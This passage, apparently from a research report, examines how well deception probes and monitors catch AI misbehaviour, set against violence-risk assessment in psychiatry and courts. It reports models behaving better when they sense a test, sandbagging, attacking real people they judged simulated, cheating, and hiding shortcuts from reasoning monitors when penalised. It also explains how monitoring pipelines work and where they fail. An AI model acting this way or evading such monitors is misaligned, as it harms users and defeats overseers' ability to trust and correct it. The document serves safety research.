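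One way to measure the effect is to use steering to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting directions associated with fake or suspicious scenarios, and in some tests the model misbehaved moderately more often. That suggests its good behaviour depended partly on suspicion. But a model that can't tell when something is suspicious may also be easier to trick into doing harm, which could explain some of the increase.

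A simpler method is to tell the model that it is in a test. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it tests one sentence in one environment. Fable 5.2 did cheat in another task, which had a flaw that nobody had planted as a trap.

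At OpenAI, by contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective of the evaluation improved its results, and telling it a wrong one made them worse. The models with the largest gaps between evaluation and real use also stated a wrong objective most often.

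These findings may be compatible. peralice's sentence announces a test and also mentions that it measures behaviour, which is close to naming the objective. A model may ignore a safety warning to finish faster if it thinks the test is about coding skill, but take extra care if it thinks the test is about safety. If so, testers need to know what a model thinks they are looking for, and a probe that only detects "this is a test" will miss that.

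A model can be dangerous when it wrongly believes it is being tested. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar behaviour in other companies' models.

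They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. This seems right, at least when the model has poor grounds for thinking so. A man who fires a real gun because he has persuaded himself it is a toy is still a danger to others.

### What independent evaluators would need

Outside evaluators need access to a model's internals before they can test a probe. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluation awareness makes this access necessary, because models increasingly adapt to tests that use only inputs and outputs. Apollo evaluates models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Tools that read activations also did worse than the alternatives in AuditBench. But access would at least let evaluators suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested and measure what changes.

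Evaluators also need control over what they publish. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, assessed Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research under an unpaid agreement, which removes one source of bias. METR drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this arrangement, unlike the tool designers in the 25 studies. Readers still can't tell what the first draft contained, but publishing both versions would fix that.

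Test sets should be sealed, so that neither the developer nor the model sees the cases in advance. Published cases leak. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, had spread through academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases the model recognised the test and decrypted the answers. A sealed set for a deception probe should include the changes that have made earlier probes fail, such as very long inputs, unfamiliar styles and role-play. Evaluators would have to replace the cases regularly, because a developer who gets detailed results can use them to tune the next probe.

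The people who label transcripts as harmful or harmless shouldn't know the probe's score, which company made the model, or who is paying for the evaluation. Murrie's experts had identical files, but their ratings differed depending on who they thought had hired them. Two people should label each transcript separately and report how often they agree. Removing names is easy, but complete blinding may be impossible because an experienced reader can sometimes recognise a model from its writing.

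Before anyone opens the test set, the developer should record the probe's threshold, the layers and tokens it will read, and the lowest acceptable result. Otherwise, the developer could keep changing these choices until the result looked good. Suppose a team tries 20 probes that all have a true AUC of 0.70, on 100 deceptive and 100 honest transcripts. The standard error of each AUC is about 0.037, so if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 0.77 on average by chance.

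The choice of layers can matter even more. Haralambiev applied the harmful-intent probe to different layers of Gemma 3 4B:

| Layers | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Harmless model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 17–24 | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| 25–33 | 78% | 64% | 100% |

Someone who chose the layers after seeing these results could report either that the probe detects every Liar or that it detects most Fanatics, without mentioning the false alarms that come with each result.

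A recorded standard is useful even when a study misses it, because readers can judge whether the shortfall matters. The researcher who tested the five small models had set a minimum AUC of 0.94 for a preliminary check. The result was 0.9365, and the researcher went ahead but disclosed the shortfall. The gap is too small to matter much here.

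## What is done once a flag is raised

A flag prevents harm only if somebody responds to it and the response works. Developers of violence risk tools have published hundreds of accuracy studies, but few trials that test whether using a tool makes anyone safer.

### Trials of risk assessment

The most encouraging trials were on psychiatric wards. In 2008 Abderhalden and colleagues reported a randomised trial on acute wards in Switzerland. On the intervention wards, nurses scored new patients on the Brøset checklist during their first days in hospital and had to consider preventive measures for anyone who scored high. After adjustment, severe aggressive incidents fell by 41% and coercive measures by 27%.

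In 2011 van de Sande and colleagues reported a similar trial with 597 patients on four wards in Rotterdam. Two wards used structured short-term assessments and the other two relied on clinical judgement. The wards with structured assessment had 68% fewer aggressive incidents, and their patients spent 45% less time in seclusion, though staff secluded patients about as often.

The true effects may be smaller. The Rotterdam trial had only two wards on each side, so a new manager or one very aggressive patient could account for much of the difference. Staff who recorded incidents also knew which wards were using the checklists. But coercion fell along with violence in both trials, so the wards didn't become safer just by locking more people up.

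A trial of the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability (START), a structured judgement tool that rates a person's strengths as well as vulnerabilities, found no benefit. Troquete and colleagues randomised 58 case managers, who looked after 632 clients at three Dutch forensic outpatient clinics. One group used START and planned care with the client, while the other provided usual care. The share of clients with a violent or criminal incident fell from 22% to 15% overall, with no significant difference between the groups. Silva wrote in 2020 that this was the only randomised trial of whether a structured judgement tool reduces violence.

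About a third of the clients in the START group never received the assessment, which would have diluted any effect. But a clinic that adopted START might also fail to assess some of its clients. Timing may matter too, because a nurse who sees a high score can talk to the patient within hours, whereas a case manager may not see a client again for weeks. The Swiss trial also required staff to consider a response to every high score, so it tested the checklist and the response together.

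If a service would treat everyone the same whatever their score, assessing them wastes time. Silva wants forensic services to concentrate on treatment and to follow British guidance on self-harm, which tells clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide.

### Whether judges act on scores

A different problem in courts is that judges can ignore the score. *Man and machine* concludes that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

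A 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues covered 22 observational studies. Introducing a risk assessment tool was associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and of reoffending (0.85). In a court that jailed half of all defendants, the first ratio would correspond to a drop to 39%. If 40% of people reoffended, the second would correspond to a drop to 36%. Viljoen and colleagues rated the evidence as weak because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

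The first randomised field trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions about release before trial, in 1,891 cases. Judges who received its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, though they would have made many of the same decisions anyway. These judges' rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool.

This result makes a large effect unlikely, but not a small one. The main outcomes occurred in about 30% of cases. If the two groups were equal in size, the margin of error on a difference between them would be about four percentage points. An odds ratio of 0.85 would mean a drop from 30% to about 27%, which the trial could easily have missed.

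Simulations suggest much larger benefits. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They estimated that following their algorithm could cut crime, mostly failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Courts would get those gains only if judges followed the algorithm, and in Virginia a sentencing tool's recommendations became less influential over time.

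### When success looks like a false alarm

Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would be violent without help. The hospital treats all 100, and the treatment prevents three quarters of the violence. Only ten patients are then violent, and a researcher who checks the records will conclude that 90 of the 100 flags were wrong. If the response prevents a share $e$ of the harm, then

$$\text{measured PPV} = \text{true PPV} \times (1-e)$$

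so a better response makes the tool look worse. A response that prevented everything would give a measured PPV of zero.

The error gets worse if somebody uses those records to build the next tool. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have discharged people who needed that care.

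Detention also hides wrong predictions, as Steadman argued about the Baxstrom patients. A judge may jail a defendant before trial because of something the record leaves out, such as a gang tattoo. Jailed defendants may therefore differ from released defendants with the same record, though researchers sometimes assume they would have behaved the same way if released.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by using the random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, and 12 of them reoffend. A lenient judge with similar cases releases 80, and 19 reoffend. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, plus 20 more, those 20 account for the seven extra reoffenders. Their reoffending rate is 35%, compared with 20% among the people both judges would release. This method can't measure the risk of defendants whom even the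 most lenient judge jails, so Kleinberg and colleagues tested a range of assumptions about them.

### Rerunning a model from the same point

A developer who interrupts an AI agent can often find out what it would have done by copying the conversation and files into a sandbox and letting the copy continue. A sandbox is an isolated computer system where the agent can do no real damage. Anthropic's experiments on destructive actions worked in a similar way, restarting transcripts just before the act.

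A model normally chooses its words partly at random, so repeating the rerun gives a probability instead of a single outcome. If 30 of 200 copies delete the customer's database, the risk at that point was about 15%. If none do, it was probably below 1.5%. The developer can also rerun transcripts that raised no flag to estimate how many dangerous ones the probe missed. Reruns can also test different responses to a flag, for example by having the system ask half of the copies to check with the user before going on.

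These results depend on how realistic the sandbox is. The simulated database has to respond as the real one would, and a model may behave differently if it detects that nothing is at stake. Reruns also leave out people's reactions. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, from Reflection AI, replayed recorded attacks on the company's model Beam. A probe would have cut the share of attempts that succeeded without raising a flag from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had never faced the probe or received feedback from it, so the replay can't measure how well the probe would work against someone trying to evade it.

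### How likely harm must be before acting

The decision to act depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $F$ be the cost of acting on a harmless case, $M$ the cost of failing to act on a harmful one, and $p$ the probability that the case is harmful. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, and doing nothing has an expected cost of $pM$. Acting is cheaper when

$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

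If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

This is why a flag can be useful even when nearly all flags are wrong. When one response in 10,000 was deceptive, only 0.9% of the imaginary probe's flags were right, but that is nine times the threshold. An unflagged response has about a 0.0005% chance of being deceptive, which is far below the threshold. The developer should therefore act on every flagged response and ignore the unflagged ones.

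The same formula also shows how heavily a decision-maker weighs one kind of error against the other. A court that detains everyone with a risk above 20% treats a missed assault as four times as bad as detaining a harmless person. *Man and machine* points out that strict and lenient judges may simply disagree about this ratio. The person deciding also may not bear the consequences of both errors. Silva writes that forensic staff feel they face punishment only for failure, which makes them cautious, while most of the harm from that caution falls on patients kept in hospital unnecessarily.

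The formula needs a calibrated probability, not a probe's raw output. It also gives strange results when someone rates a miss as vastly worse than a false alarm. If the ratio were a million to one, the threshold would be 0.0001%, and even unflagged responses would be above it. The flag would then make no difference, because the developer would have to act on every response. In that case it would be better to build safeguards that apply to all responses, such as limits on what the model can access.

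### Why several small steps beat one big one

The formula applies only if acting prevents all the harm. Suppose instead that a response has a downside of $c$ in every case and prevents a share $e$ of the harm. It is then worth using when $p > c/(eM)$. If the response doesn't work, $e$ is zero and no probability is high enough to justify it.

When several responses are available, the developer should move to a more expensive one only if the extra protection is worth the extra cost. The table gives invented figures for an agent that might cause $1 million in damage.

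| Response | Cost | Harm prevented | Best choice when the risk is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the transcript | Almost nothing | 0% | Below 0.0002% |
| Second automated check | $1 | 50% | 0.0002% to 0.016% |
| Human review | $50 | 80% | 0.016% to 3.3% |
| Pause the task | $5,000 | 95% | 3.3% to 70% |
| Withdraw the model from the customer | $40,000 | 100% | Above 70% |

For example, moving from review to a pause costs $4,950 more and prevents another 15% of the harm ($150,000), so it pays when the risk is above 4,950/150,000, or 3.3%.

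A developer who could only withdraw the model or do nothing would withdraw it at any risk above 4%. At a risk of 3%, the developer would do nothing, at an expected cost of $30,000, although human review would cost about $6,000. At 10%, the developer would withdraw the model at a cost of $40,000, although a pause would cost $10,000, including the harm it failed to prevent. Having only these two options would therefore lead the developer to do too little about some flags and too much about others.

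Small steps also produce information. A reviewer who reads the transcript may find an obvious innocent explanation, or evidence that raises the estimated risk from 1% to 80%. The reviewer would find neither if the only options were to shut everything down or do nothing.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has used a similar series of steps while training its most capable models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that activation classifiers check every token the model produces and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which read the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams should pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

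This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which makes sense if a miss would do far more harm than a pause. But it could hold up a lot of work if false alarms were common or hard to rule out, and OpenAI doesn't say how many there are. It estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI took larger steps for other reasons. In July it stopped internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing kinds of failure its tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company then used those failures to design new tests. In August it stopped reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The August decisions followed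 a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. They show that a developer will sometimes accept a substantial delay, but a probe's score didn't prompt them.

### Screening in two stages

Two-stage screening uses a quick test on everyone and a more intensive one only on the cases the quick test can't rule out. The first test should miss very little, because the second can remove its false alarms but is never run on the cases the first one missed.

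*A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia* (Singh, Grann and colleagues, 2012) describes such a test, designed using Swedish records on 13,806 discharged patients. Guidelines recommended a violence assessment for everyone with schizophrenia, which could take several hours per patient. The screening tool takes almost no time. It gives one point each for being male, being young (with a cut-off at 32), having a criminal conviction, abusing alcohol and abusing drugs. Patients with fewer than two points skip the detailed assessment.

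The researchers developed the tool on half of the patients. These were the results after one year:

| Points | Patients | Convicted of a violent crime | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 605 | 1 | 0.17% |
| 1 | 1,754 | 5 | 0.29% |
| 2 or more | 4,286 | 41 | 0.96% |

The tool screened out 2,359 patients, and 99.7% of them had no violent conviction within the year, only slightly more than the 99.3% of all patients who had none. The more useful result is that the hospital could skip more than a third of its detailed assessments and miss six of the 47 violent patients. The tool did about as well in three further groups of 2,301 patients each.

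Singh and colleagues chose the cut-off by judging that missing a violent patient was worse than assessing a harmless one, without quantifying either harm. In their results, screening out the patients with one point avoids 1,754 assessments and misses five violent patients, or about 350 assessments per miss. Also screening out those with two points would avoid another 2,155 and miss another 15, or about 144 per miss. Their cut-off of two is therefore best if a miss is between 144 and 350 times as bad as an assessment. This assumes that the detailed assessment would lead to something that prevents the violence, which the START trial gives reason to doubt.

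Anthropic used the same approach to check whether Claude Mythos Preview was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, on tests of dangerous abilities. According to Anthropic, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded 1,000 transcripts. A researcher then read the 20 transcripts or excerpts with suspicious grades and found one case of behaviour related to sandbagging. There, Mythos Preview had found the answers to its task and chose a less accurate cheating solution to look less suspicious. In four others, it had turned down a chance to cheat and accepted a worse score. A developer who had punished every suspicious grade would have discouraged the model from refusing to cheat, which is behaviour the developer wanted.

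### Probes as the first stage

For a model in public use, the test that takes less compute is usually a probe, and the one that takes more is a language model that reads the text. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed such systems. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* explains that developers pair the two because probes alone have usually been less accurate.

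In that paper, published in November 2026, researchers tried to make a probe accurate enough to work alone. They trained it on more than a million labelled chunks of agent transcripts, each containing a single request, action or explanation. They compared the probe with text monitors running on general-purpose models. The monitor running on Kimi K3 caught more harmful chunks than the other text monitors. They set every threshold so that at most 5% of harmless transcripts in a separate validation set would raise a flag.

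| Share flagged | Probe | Kimi K3 reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful transcripts | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless transcripts | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe was much better at finding where the harm occurred, but hardly better at identifying which transcripts contained harm. It needed less computing power, and when run on its own processor it slowed the model's output by only 0.6%. Kimi K3 raised fewer false alarms on ordinary coding sessions, although there it processed whole sessions instead of checking each part as it arrived. The text monitors did better on short, isolated requests when the threshold was strict.

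Locating the harm matters because a system can block an action only before it happens. Of the 2,828 harmful transcripts, the probe's first flag came before or during the first harmful chunk in 66%. It came later in 28%, and 6% had no flag. When the flag came later, a response could limit further damage but might be too late to prevent the first harmful step.

By these figures, a two-stage system that blocked a transcript only when both the probe and Kimi K3 flagged it would catch between 86.7% and 92.6% of harmful transcripts, depending on how much their misses overlapped. On ordinary coding sessions, if the thresholds carried over, Kimi K3 would have to read only those the probe flagged, about one in 180, and the final false alarm rate would be at most 0.03%. A developer could catch some of the missed cases by lowering the probe's threshold, which would send more sessions to Kimi K3.

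### Training against a flag

A developer might also respond to a flag by training the model not to set it off. For instance, reinforcement learning could include a penalty whenever a monitor finds evidence of cheating. The model may then stop cheating or keep cheating in a way the monitor no longer detects. The flags stop in both cases, so the developer can't use the monitor to find out which has happened.

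Google found an example of the second outcome in one of its training runs, which had accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

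Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs in its solutions suggest, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But this was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

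Such accidents are easy to overlook. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the process that assigned rewards. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Keeping the reasoning away from the reward may not be enough. In small experiments reported in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised models for admitting in their final answers that they had cheated. The models also stopped mentioning the cheating in their reasoning, which the penalty didn't cover.

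Similar pressure could make a probe less reliable. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic never used feature activations as a direct training signal, though it fixed some of the problems they revealed. In the case of the emptied files, a developer could restore the missing deletion tool without penalising the "guilt and shame" feature, which would remove a reason for the behaviour and put little pressure on the feature. But some pressure remains if a developer keeps changing the training until the flags stop. Out of ten versions of a model, the one with the fewest flags might be the best behaved, or it might be the one whose bad behaviour the features are worst at detecting.

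### The case for some training on detectors

Refusing ever to train on a detector also has a drawback, because the detector may contain the best available information about what the model is doing wrong. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of stronger OpenAI models and catch them cheating on coding tasks. When they added this monitor to the reward, a small amount of training made the models more capable and better behaved, but with more training the models hid their intentions and still cheated at a significant rate.

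A modest amount of such training might therefore be worthwhile, if a developer could tell when to stop. Suppose a model deceives users in 100 of every million responses and a probe catches 95 of those, leaving five undetected. Training on the probe halves the deception to 50 but reduces the probe's sensitivity to 50%, so 25 deceptive responses now go undetected, five times as many as before. At that sensitivity, training would have to cut deception by 90% to keep the number of undetected cases at five.

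A developer trying this could use one detector for training and keep another only for testing. If the second detector also raised fewer flags after training, that would be some evidence that the model had really improved. The evidence would be weak if both detectors had learned from the same examples, because training might have made the problem undetectable to both. Cases where the developer already knows whether the model misbehaved, such as sandbox tasks with a recorded outcome, would give a better check. Reflection AI's researchers want to investigate whether probe scores can be a useful training signal, and they consider the question open, especially for models that deliberately try to avoid detection.
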